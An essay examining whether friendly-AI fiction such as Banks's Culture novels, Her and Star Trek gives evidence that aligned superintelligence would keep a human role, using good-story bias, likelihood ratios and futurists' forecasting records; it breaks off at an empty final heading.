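# Fiction and the expectation that a good AI future keeps a human role

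## What is being inferred from stories about friendly AI?

Many famous stories about artificial intelligence (AI) are frightening, but others feature machines that are far cleverer than people and kind to them. The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* places the two kinds at opposite poles of the popular imagination. Its examples are James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a computer system sets out to exterminate humanity, and the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, in which machines called Minds do all the work and leave people free for art and extreme sports. Some people use the kinder stories to describe what success with AI would look like. People still have a part to play in those stories, but it is not obvious whether that is a reason to expect the same of a real future.

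Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave a clear example on 19 November 2025, during a panel at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. According to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025), Musk said he always recommends the Culture books to people who want a sense of "a probable positive AI future". He predicted that work would be optional in 10 or 20 years, much as growing vegetables is optional for someone who can buy them in a shop. Shibu (2025), in *Elon Musk, Richest Person in the World, Claims Technology Will Make Money*, noted that he offered no evidence for this prediction.

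One remark at an investment conference is limited evidence of where Musk's forecast came from. He may have reached it by thinking about robots and then picked Banks as an illustration. But Fortune (2026) reported that he has cited the novels as his inspiration, and the historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026) that Musk's ideas about the impact of AI come straight from the novelist. The step from the novel to the forecast is worth examining whether or not Banks inspired it.

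### Three familiar patterns

In the coexistence pattern, people and superior machines share a society. The standard example is the Culture, a rich society without money where the Minds run the economy and protect the citizens. The citizens have lives full of adventure, though UnHerd (2019) calls them "bit-players".

The helpful companion is a smaller and cosier machine. The droids C-3PO and R2-D2 in *Star Wars* and the talking ship's computer in *Star Trek* assist the people at the centre of the adventure. Musk also used this pattern on the Washington panel, when he asked who wouldn't want their own C-3PO or R2-D2.

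In other stories, the AI leaves. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system, who outgrows him and leaves with the other systems for somewhere she cannot explain. Afterwards, he writes a letter to his former wife and watches the sun come up with an old friend.

The machines in these stories have little in common. The Minds in the Culture novels govern, the droids in Star Wars serve, and Samantha in Her leaves. Yet each story keeps a human near the center of the plot. Storytellers generally need one there, so the agreement between the stories may be weaker evidence than it seems that a good AI future would keep a role for humans.

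### The inference, written out

The inference depends on two terms, superintelligence and aligned AI. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best people at practically every mental task. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, traces the worry about it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it could cause a catastrophe if its goals did not match human values. Aligned AI is AI whose aims and conduct serve what people want or what is good for them. This definition is vague, because people disagree about whose wants count, and what people want is not always good for them. O'Connell points to the same vagueness when he describes "human values" as "whatever we might judge those to be".

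With those terms in place, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The good AI futures that we can picture contain people who matter.
2. What we can picture guides what we expect.
3. So, if AI is aligned, people will matter.

Few people would state the argument this baldly, but writing it out shows that its steps are about different things. Premise 1 describes the stories and daydreams available to us, and the three patterns above support it. Premise 2 is a claim about psychology. The conclusion is about what the world will be like after the arrival of a technology that nobody has built yet.

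Premise 2 has some informal support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he tried to introduce the subject, more than half the time the first response mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. This is one man's experience, and it concerns where people start, which may not be where they end up. Two of his three examples are also about hostile machines. Still, if films shape people's initial fears about AI, they probably shape their initial hopes too.

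The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Together they explain why a person might come to believe that people will matter, but they do not give a reason to think that belief is true. The argument needs another premise, something like "the good futures we can picture are a fair sample of the futures that aligned AI would produce". Without it, the reasoning fits the definition in LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, which is drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected to write fiction.

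Yudkowsky reports a reply from the people he was complaining about. They said that nobody claims the novel is true, but its author tried to visualize the future, so why throw away thinking that somebody has already done? This is reasonable, since a novelist who spends decades on an imagined society will notice things that a casual forecaster misses. But the reply only defends fiction as a source of ideas to examine. For the missing premise to hold, fiction would also have to depict outcomes roughly in proportion to how likely they are.

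### Possible, desirable, probable

Musk's phrase "a probable positive AI future" runs together claims that need different kinds of support.

One inference is that nothing in physics or in the nature of minds rules out people living well beside superintelligent machines. If a novelist works through the details of such a future and no contradiction turns up, that is some evidence for the inference, though not much, because a novelist can skip the hard parts. A long-time Banks reader, writing in Language Log's *The future of AI*, found the Culture "attractive and emotionally plausible" but thought some of the physics problematic, and suspected that AI of that kind might take centuries or millennia rather than decades.

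Another claim is that the future is desirable. Novels may be most useful here because they let readers try out a way of life before anyone has to live it. In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor recommends several, including Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), a gentle story about a monk and a robot. She wants readers to recover some hope and get to work, and her case for the book doesn't depend on its world being likely. Admirers of a fictional world may also disagree about whether it is good. Whether the Culture is a utopia or a dystopia is "a question of perspective", according to UnHerd.

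The forecast at issue, which is narrower than either of these, is that people will probably keep a role that matters if AI is aligned. This conditional probability, P(role | aligned), can be high or low regardless of how likely one thinks aligned AI is.

Suppose a researcher gives aligned superintelligence a 20% chance, and thinks that if it arrives, people are 95% likely to keep a role that matters. Her probability that both happen is 0.20 × 0.95, or 19%. The 95% is a strong claim about a world nobody has seen, even though most people would call her a pessimist overall. Her doubt that aligned superintelligence will arrive is not evidence for what would happen to people if it did.

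Real forecasters mix gloom and hope in a similar way. O'Connell reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest, put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at about 10%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed. That estimate doesn't cover what people would be doing if they survived. According to heise online's *Musk warns*, Musk warned of a "Terminator"-like future in a May 2025 speech in Riyadh, in which he also promised a "universally high income".

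Much of the criticism of Musk's forecast also does not address P(role | aligned). Ferguson lists four assumptions behind Banks's universe. Two concern space travel and alien life; the others are that AI brings limitless abundance and that its priorities are aligned with those of humans and similar species. He thinks both AI assumptions are very unlikely. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, collected further doubts from economists. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that robots remain expensive, and Samuel Solomon of Temple University asked whether everyone would share in the wealth. These are good objections to the timetable and to the odds of reaching a world like the Culture. A reader could accept them all and still assume, without having thought about it, that people would have a place in such a world.

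### Five parts of a human role

The claim that "people will matter" is also too vague to assess. A recognizable human role is a part in the world that people today would see as mattering, and at least five different things could fit that description.

The most familiar human role is needed work. On the Washington panel, Huang gave the example of radiology, saying that AI had largely taken over reading scans but hospitals were hiring more radiologists, because the purpose of the job is to diagnose disease and faster reading lets them see more patients. If he is right, today's radiologists have needed work. But his explanation assumes that there is part of the job AI can't do as well as they can, and superintelligence by definition leaves very few tasks like that.

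People might also keep a say over the future, as voters do when they can remove a government and have the next one change course. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk called it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, and compared the idea to chimpanzees being in charge of people. He still described the most likely outcome as an age of "amazing abundance". So a person can be optimistic about the AI future while expecting humans to lose something that others would consider part of a good one.

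Understanding the world is separate from being safe or having work. When Samantha leaves Theodore in *Her*, she can't tell him where she is going because he wouldn't be able to follow the explanation. Nobody has harmed him or taken his job, but he can't grasp the most important event in his world.

Mattering to other people looks more secure. Theodore's friend Amy, who sits with him on the roof at the end of *Her*, wants him there rather than a better conversationalist. A machine could outperform a friend at every task without becoming that friend. But this part may depend on the others more than it seems to. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that people get satisfaction from meaningful relationships and that most of those relationships currently come from work. If work disappeared, people would need other ways to form them.

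The last part is remaining recognizably human in body and mind. Ferguson describes Banks's humans as engineered to physical perfection and able to change sex about as casually as they would change a hairstyle. The essay *The Culture novels as a dystopia* adds that in many ways they don't behave like modern humans. Many readers would enjoy such a life, and some would call it an improvement, but it is less clear whether these are the people whose survival the reader was hoping for.

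A future could keep any one part of the human role and lose the rest. At the end of *Her*, Theodore has a friend, an ordinary body and little idea of what has happened. Someone who says that aligned AI will leave a human role therefore needs to say which part they mean, because evidence for one part may be worthless for another.

### Needed and reserved roles

A further distinction, between reserved and needed roles, applies to all five. Suppose a father could make dinner in half an hour but lets his seven-year-old daughter cook instead. It takes her an hour, but she enjoys it and he enjoys watching her. If she wanders off to play, dinner is ready sooner and is probably better. She has a reserved role, one that is left to a person by choice although somebody or something else could fill it better. Now suppose the father has broken his wrist and nobody else is home. If the daughter wanders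 off, the family goes hungry. She now has a needed role, meaning that the result would be worse without her.

Musk's vegetable garden is a reserved role, because buying vegetables is easier than growing them, but some people grow them because they like it. He suggested one candidate for a needed role at the VivaTech conference in 2024. He said that the thinking part of the brain works to satisfy the older part, which houses instinct and feeling, and that perhaps people will be to AI what the older part is to the thinking part, so that "we may give AI meaning" (Language Log has the transcript). He hedged the idea heavily, and the brain analogy describes how things might go without giving a reason to expect it. The idea has some merit, since aligned AI serves people and therefore needs people to serve. But a hospital needs patients in the same sense, and few patients would call that their role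 in the world.

The two kinds of role can be hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on what counts as the result. The daughter is replaceable if her father just wants food on the table, but not if he wants a dinner that she made. Some human roles might likewise survive superintelligence if people value a song or a meal partly because a person made it. How many such roles there would be depends on what people value, which we can't determine from stories.

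The difference between a reserved role and a needed one matters most for how long the role lasts. A reserved role lasts only as long as whoever could take it over chooses not to. A needed role gives its holder some leverage, since others lose something if she stops. The girl whose father can cook well without her has no such leverage. A human vote on the future is a needed role if it improves decisions, but a reserved one if wiser machines put up with it out of kindness, even if the voting procedure is the same.

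The expectation of a lasting human role is overconfident if people hold it with more certainty than their reasons justify. Someone who feels 95% sure when their reasons support only 60% is overconfident, even if the future turns out as they expected. Similarly, a traveler might be certain that the night train will be on time because the trains in her favorite novel always were. Her certainty is unjustified, but that is no reason to think the train will be late.

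## Can stories that need human characters be evidence about real futures?

A novelist who sets a story among kind, superintelligent machines has to find something for the people to do. Plots depend on choices with something at stake, and if a machine can make every important choice better, it is hard to see why a reader should care what the humans decide. Readers also like to follow minds that resemble their own. The forum post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* gives *Star Trek* as an example. The ships have AI as capable as a person, but the writers keep humans in charge. When they do give serious work to a machine, the holographic Doctor, they also give him humanlike emotions. According to the post, the writers make these choices because audiences would not enjoy watching machines do the work while people sit idle.

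Writing the machine's side is hard too, because the author has to supply its thoughts. Some cleverness is easy to fake. A crime writer knows who the murderer is before the detective does, and can spend a week on a remark that the detective makes in a second. The same tricks work for a mind that merely thinks very fast, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called "weakly superhuman" in *Technological Singularity*. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in ways that speed can't provide, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. To write a strongly superhuman mind in any detail, the author would have to think of what it would think of. Vinge reported that the science-fiction writers who tried hardest to get the technology right increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

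In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge explained that he invented "zones of thought", regions of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible, because he needed somewhere to set stories. He acknowledged that this was a magical assumption. He credited Charles Stross with courage for following events past the arrival of superhuman minds in the novel *Accelerando*, but recalled Stross saying that by the chapters set in the 2070s he was no longer seriously claiming that things would be like that.

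When Vinge wrote an essay instead of a novel, he did not need human characters, and the best future he could describe was rather different. He hoped that humans would become their own successors. For those who stayed as they were, he hoped for kind treatment, perhaps including "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". That is at most a reserved role, with a pretense that makes it feel needed. This is only one writer's case, but it suggests that the form greatly affects the role a writer gives humans.

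These pressures on writers act as a selection filter, letting readers see only some cases, and they favor some parts of a human role more than others. An adventure needs people whose actions change what happens, so its characters tend to have needed work or a say over the future. A love story needs only people who matter to each other, so *Her* can work without giving any human an indispensable job. Almost any story needs characters with recognizable minds. So even a reader who forgets to allow for the filter should not assume that humans are needed in every novel with a human hero.

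### Good-story bias

Because stories need human characters, treating them as evidence about real futures invites a mistake that Nick Bostrom called good-story bias in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible, then scenarios that make good stories will seem more familiar and more real than they should. The premise is reasonable, since so much of what people hear about the future is entertainment.

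His example is human extinction that comes without warning, with no other civilization to take over. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch, so few people have seen it on screen. He advises giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

Bostrom put all of this conditionally, and he called the wider evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. *Not Built to Think About AI* offers a mechanism, the availability heuristic, which is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed sixteen times as many. It argues that when people try to imagine superhuman AI, every example that comes to mind is fictional. The study was about real deaths, though, so it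 supports the argument only by analogy. Finding out how far stories move beliefs requires experiments with actual stories.

Forecasters, as well as audiences, can introduce the bias. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* describes it as optimizing predictions to sound good as stories, "when nature optimizes for no such thing". *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the COVID-19 pandemic nine years later. A scientist known for helping to eradicate smallpox consulted on the film, in which the virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, some within 48 hours. The post puts the real fatality rate for people under 70 at between 0.005% and 1%, with death usually taking at least two weeks.

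That comparison shows fairly well what the filter does and doesn't distort. The film-makers were right that a new virus could spread around the world and that governments would respond with restrictions, but they exaggerated the parts that made the film exciting. The outline of *Contagion* was a better guide than its numbers, though it isn't obvious in advance which parts of a film are outline. In novels about friendly AI, the importance of the human characters is probably one of the exaggerated parts.

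The post also proposes three questions for testing a prediction: whether it could be the plot of a successful film, whether it would make for interesting times, and whether it promises things in the next three or four decades. For Musk's forecast that work will be optional within 10 to 20 years, the answer to all three is arguably yes, which on this test is a reason for a little more skepticism. The test is crude, since the answers would also have been yes for some real events, such as the moon landings.

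Bostrom was writing about disasters, but his reasoning also covers good futures. In one such future, machines run everything well, people are healthy and fond of each other, and nothing anyone does has much effect beyond their private life. This would be nearly as hard to film as sudden extinction, for a similar reason, so someone who has absorbed many stories may find it less believable than they should. But a world where people are still needed to sign off paperwork would also make a bad film. Good-story bias is a reason to distrust the exciting version of a human role, but the boring futures include some in which people are needed.

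### What a story leaves out of a forecast

Yudkowsky argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that toning down a story's drama is not enough to correct for the bias, because a storyteller has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can spread her belief over many. He parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Nobody could read a whole novel like this, so even when the characters don't know what happens next, the author has to decide.

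An author picks one line of events and has to fill it with detail, which makes the story less likely to be right. For example, if five independent details each had an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all five were correct would be about 33%. Yudkowsky thinks readers miss this because a short label makes the whole bundle feel like a single idea. Someone who asks whether the future will be like the Culture is asking about the end of money, the good nature of the Minds and the habits of the citizens at once.

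He next considers how the bundle came up for discussion at all. A bit of evidence, in his sense, is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one future among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. Somebody with 98 bits would have four candidates left and need only two more bits to choose between them. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a candidate worth considering, and a person who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step. The 100 is only illustrative, since nobody can count possible futures, but the point doesn't depend on that number.

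Starting from a film also limits what people discuss. Yudkowsky says that journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if it had to be one of the two. Asking whether we will get the *Terminator* or the Culture has the same defect. Both give the human characters something to do, whether fighting an enemy or having adventures. Neither is a future in which people are safe and comfortable but have no important role, and someone who only argues about those two options may never think of it.

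Yudkowsky objects that people cite the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films as a precedent, as if it had really happened on a planet similar to Earth. He accepts that viewers don't take the films for prophecy, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war. He once treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't raise intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveler in one of Vinge's novels, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that Tunç didn't exist.

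He could properly have said that Vinge chose to write Tunç that way, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's best forecast. Yudkowsky allows that this choice deserves some weight as evidence. That concession is useful because it lets a reader treat a made-up event as a small piece of testimony from a real person who had thought about the subject. When a novelist has also given reasons outside the fiction, as Banks did in an essay on the Culture, a reader can weigh those reasons and set the plot aside.

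Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against many stories than against a single one, because ten novelists who pick ten different outcomes together produce something like a range of possibilities. But how often each outcome appears reflects what people like to write and buy, so a reader who wants to learn from those proportions has to ask how different the stories would be if the future were going to turn out differently.

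### What twenty stories should do to a belief

That question has a standard measure, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, a reader turns her probability into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader who hasn't read any stories about friendly machines thinks there is a 40% chance that aligned AI would leave people a needed role. Whether or not that claim is true, 95% of such stories would show people in a needed role, because writers want those characters. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, and she should stay at 40% however many of the stories she reads.

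Bostrom describes the same mistake in reasoning about life on Earth. Life's survival here until now doesn't show that life is resilient. Even if life dies out on nearly every planet like ours, anyone around to consider the question will be on a planet where it survived.

Suppose the reader overlooks the filter and treats each story as modest evidence for the expectation, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The first story raises her probability from 40% to 50%, which seems reasonable. After twenty stories, she has multiplied her odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and her probability is above 99.9%, even though she has learned only that novelists like to write about people.

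A ratio of exactly 1 may be a little too low. Although the future can't influence a novel, the facts that would make the claim true might already be visible. Perhaps machines will never replace some part of human judgment, and a perceptive author has noticed this. If stories show a needed human role 95% of the time when the claim is true and about 91.3% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.04. One story then raises the reader's probability for the claim from 40% to about 41%. Twenty stories would raise it to about 59%, but only if they are independent.

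The stories aren't independent evidence, because writers read each other and studios copy what sold. If three of the twenty authors worked out the human role for themselves and the other seventeen borrowed it, the reader has closer to three pieces of evidence than twenty, and her estimate should be about 43%.

Nobody has measured the true ratio, and an admirer of science fiction could argue for a higher one. But if 95% of stories show a needed role when the claim is true, a ratio of 1.3 would mean that only 73% show one when it is false. More than a quarter of the stories in that world would be about people nobody needs, which seems like a lot given what audiences like.

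### Where a belief came from

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the reader at 40%, and she would be wrong to go lower just because she learned that her confidence came from novels. The traveler who trusted a novel about her night train had a poor source, but the train could still be on time. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Learning that a source is uninformative removes whatever support it seemed to give, and the claim should then be judged on the other reasons for it.

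This limits how far Bostrom's advice applies. The reader whose estimate rose to 99.9% should return to 40%. If her 40% came from independent reasons, lowering it further to allow for good-story bias would correct the same error twice. The right correction is hard to judge in practice because few people can say what they believed about robots before encountering them in fiction. The sensible response is probably to look for independent reasons.

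The same applies to people who expect machines to make humanity pointless. Many novelists have written gloomy books about comfort and idleness, but these books are no better evidence about the future than Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

### Stories as thought experiments

Many defenders of fiction would say that counting stories misses their value. A single story can show that an arrangement is conceivable, or suggest a possibility nobody had thought to examine, however few other stories do the same. The philosopher Catherine Elgin goes further in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014). She compares a work of fiction to a laboratory experiment, in which a scientist controls the conditions so that some feature of the world stands out. A novelist does something similar with invented people, and readers can then look for the same feature in real life.

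Gregory Currie, another philosopher, doubts much of this in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). A philosopher's thought experiment is usually short and other philosophers criticize it, whereas a novel is long and full of detail that holds the reader's attention without helping anyone check the inference. Readers may feel they have learned something when nobody has tested whether they have.

The disagreement seems to depend on whether a reader can check the step from the set-up to the outcome, which can vary within a single story. In *Her*, Samantha learns much faster than Theodore and outgrows him. Viewers can compare this with what they know of friendships and marriages. It suggests that people might lose their understanding of the world before they lose anything else, a hypothesis worth taking seriously. Elgin's account fits this part of the film well. But Samantha and the other systems then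 leave peacefully and the humans get their old world back, which fast learning doesn't imply. Spike Jonze could have had the systems stay and run the economy, so their departure gives viewers almost no reason to expect real systems to leave.

Even the good part of the film supports only a conditional claim, roughly that if a companion learns this fast, it may outgrow you. Like any thought experiment, the film doesn't show how likely its premise is to come true.

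### Stories that leave people without a role

Some stories feature superior minds that don't need people. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) consists largely of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war and eventually stops talking to humans. In Ted Chiang's "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000), enhanced "metahumans" have taken over research, and ordinary scientists try to interpret the results. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer that must protect people makes everyone immortal and grants nearly every wish. The heroine, Caroline, amuses herself by dying in elaborate ways, knowing the machine will always bring her back.

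The writers gave things up to make these choices, which fits the idea of a filter. Lem mostly did without a plot. Chiang did without characters, and his story is a few pages long and takes the form of a journal article. Williams kept both plot and characters, but he ended up giving Caroline a decisive part, because she and the machine's creator bring down the whole arrangement.

Exceptions like these can count for more than ordinary stories. With the invented figures that gave a ratio of 1.04, a story without a needed role turns up 5% of the time if the claim is true and about 8.7% of the time if it is false. Reading one would lower the reader's confidence in the claim from 40% to about 28%, and she would need to read around fourteen ordinary stories to return to 40%. But if the figures are 95% and 95%, exceptions turn up 5% of the time in both cases, so they are as uninformative as ordinary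 stories, even though they are rare.

An exception is informative to the extent that the author wrote it because the outcome seemed likely, and would have written something else otherwise. It is stronger evidence if the author gave up readers or money to write it. But authors may also want to be original or to make fun of something. Chiang's story jokes about scientists with nothing left to discover, and it first appeared in the scientific journal *Nature*, whose readers were an ideal audience for that joke.

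It also matters whether the machines are aligned. Chiang's superior minds are enhanced humans, and Lem's computer doesn't particularly serve anyone. Prime Intellect is the closest match, since it tries to look after people. The novel shows that a writer can imagine a protective superintelligence that leaves people with nothing they need to do, though it is only one example.

### How Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did as forecasters

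Science-fiction writers might deserve more credit than a ratio of 1.04 if they are good at predicting things. Holden Karnofsky describes a test of this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he asked Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and he wanted forecasters who weren't famous for having been right.

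Arb gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and collected the predictions it could find. Karnofsky's summary covers those made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages below exclude predictions that Arb judged ambiguous or near misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
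| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky found Asimov's record quite good and Heinlein's bad, with Clarke's somewhere in between. Gavin Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

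A good score is hard to define, because anyone can score highly by predicting obvious things. Arb tried to allow for this by rating the predictions' difficulty, but the ratings are judgments made long after the event. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually filled one in from the same author's average.

A bigger limitation for this question is that Arb never used fiction as a source. The scores show how these men did in essays and interviews, where they were free to say that something was uncertain or dull. They don't show that the events in their novels came true at a similar rate. Asimov said he had no gift for prophecy. Big Issue recounts his example, a short story called "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain and came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top.

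Dan Luu, who writes about software, reached a gloomier conclusion about futurists in general. He checked Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that none of those he could score did better than 10%, even though he gave credit for predictions that came true for reasons other than the futurist's own. He also criticized Karnofsky for reading the data on another futurist, Ray Kurzweil, too favorably. He did not rescore the Big Three, so his results don't overturn Arb's. The people he found to be more accurate mostly had deep knowledge of the field they were predicting, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about the effects of superintelligence on human life.

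Karnofsky's figures also suggest that the writers were better at predicting technology than its effects. Across the three writers, 110 predictions about what technology would be able to do were right and 106 were wrong, or 51% correct. Subtracting these from the overall totals leaves predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, of which 61 were right and 112 wrong, or 35% correct. The gap appears for each of the three men, although the two groups of predictions may not have been equally difficult. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly observes that futurists show little ability to predict the long-term social consequences of technology. Whether people would still be needed alongside superintelligent machines is a question about such consequences.

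## What role do people have in the Culture novels?

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asked around for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that people would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain M. Banks's Culture series. In *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Norman counts ten books in the series, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). If any hopeful story shows people keeping an important role alongside superintelligent machines, this series should.

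Banks also wrote about the Culture outside the novels, in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). He began by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, then explained how it works and why he thought AI might cooperate with people.

### Life on an Orbital

Most citizens live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometers across that orbit a star. The surface is mostly countryside, with fast transport to the towns. Banks puts the Culture's population at thirty trillion. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, and for about three centuries their bodies are like those of people in their mid-twenties. They can switch off pain, release drugs into their blood by thinking about it, and change sex over about a year. The most common household is large and includes several generations of loosely related people.

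Nobody in the Culture needs a job. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, and human labor is, in Banks's words, "indistinguishable from play". Some processes need intelligent supervision, which people may enjoy providing, but he adds that the Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match how much its members want to do. Supervision is therefore almost by definition a role reserved for people. In an interview that Roberts (2014) conducted by email in 2010, Banks said that citizens also make art because they enjoy it, not to prove their brilliance, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better.

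The Culture has no laws, only manners, and almost no one in it is forced to do anything. Rude people stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and is assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again. People who dislike this can leave, but they lose access to the Culture's technology.

### Who runs the place

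Each Orbital has a Hub, a controlling AI that is often a Mind. The Hub runs or helps to run transport, factories and communications. A starship is in effect a Mind's body and doesn't need a crew. Banks describes the humans aboard as having a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", a phrase he repeated in a later interview, *In conversation with David Conyers*.

Anyone in the Culture can propose a ballot on any issue, and everyone it affects, human or machine, can vote. A Hub or another machine then usually carries out the decision, with humans taking turns as something like liaison officers. This is a little odd, because Banks argues elsewhere in the essay that a planned economy needs the "decisive participation" of its citizens in designing and implementing the plans as well as choosing the goals. The Culture's citizens still help choose the goals, but they have largely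 handed over the rest to machines. Banks thinks the Culture has gone beyond a planned economy, but he doesn't explain why participation would matter less there.

The best evidence that the votes count comes from the Idiran War, the background to *Consider Phlebas*. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority who opposed the war broke away and declared themselves neutral. This was a real choice about the future, but the Minds voted too, and it is hard to see how the people on a ship could have joined the breakaway group if the ship had disagreed.

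### "The urge not to feel useless"

The novels' plots mostly take place elsewhere. Contact is the section of the Culture that finds, studies and sometimes interferes with other civilizations. Contact includes Special Circumstances, which Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes as the "dirty tricks section". Special Circumstances employs spies, soldiers and other people with unusual talents.

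In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks explains why the Culture does good works abroad. It can satisfy every desire of its people and machines from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless", and these works are its only justification for a life of pleasure at home.

Most citizens never join Contact, but Banks writes that its good works let them feel "vicariously useful". They can feel this without being useful themselves, much as football fans watching on television can enjoy their team's win without affecting the score.

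In the novel, the machines feel this urge too. If the Minds needed to feel useful, people might be important to them as somebody to look after. In Banks's 1994 essay, however, a desire to experience things has largely replaced the AIs' need to feel useful, and the galaxy offers them plenty to experience without humans.

### Banks's reasons

In a 2008 CNN interview quoted in the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008), Banks called the Culture "my secular heaven" and said he would absolutely live there. He put this down to wish fulfilment. The attractions he listed were drug glands, very long orgasms, changes of sex, control over pain and skin that toughens without blistering, none of which depends on being needed by other people.

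This was a defense of the Culture as desirable, but Banks was much less sure that it was likely. He told Roberts that AI was probably inevitable, but that human beings might be too stupid and aggressive to become like the Culture without changing their genes. If he had to bet, he would be "wagering on the side of the cynics". He was more cheerful about the very long run and thought people might stumble into utopia by accident, but he was still less confident than anyone who cites the novels as a probable future.

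Banks did offer arguments for why machines like the Minds might want people around, and these should be judged like the arguments in any other essay. In one, he concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, but thinks it quite possible that they would agree to help, especially if their makers could shape the software with this in mind. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument that AI could be aligned, which a reader asking what people would do in a world with aligned AI has already assumed.

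Banks's more original argument is that a curious AI would want the universe to stay varied, and people are part of that variety. Many people fear a machine that fills the universe with copies of itself, but he thinks an intelligent machine would find this boring, because the pleasure of understanding comes from meeting something unknown.

Being interesting is not very good protection. Entomologists find beetles fascinating and still kill them to study them. Human beings would also have to stay interesting for thousands of years, in competition with everything else in the galaxy. The argument also assumes that the AI is curious. The Culture's AIs are curious because the AIs that design them make them want to experience and understand things, so the argument from curiosity partly depends on the one about design.

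Banks also writes that the Culture began as an alliance of ships and habitats that relied on each other to survive in space, with humans and AIs cooperating in that struggle. Later, technology made survival easy and the society's aims became moral ones. This plausibly explains how a habit of cooperation could start. Habits can outlast their causes, as many political institutions have, but the humans have nothing left to bargain with once survival is easy.

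These arguments support the idea that people might survive and that the machines might treat them well, but not that the machines would need them. Banks seems to have agreed. *Consider Phlebas* includes a few humans, called Referers, whose intuition can rival the predictions of the Minds. They were the clearest case of humans at home in the Culture doing something important that the Minds could not. When a reader asked why they had vanished from the later books, Banks replied, in GamesRadar+'s *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, that they were "one of my weaker inventions". He said it was silly to think that, after thousands of years of AI, machines couldn't do this for themselves.

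### Yudkowsky and the extra lion

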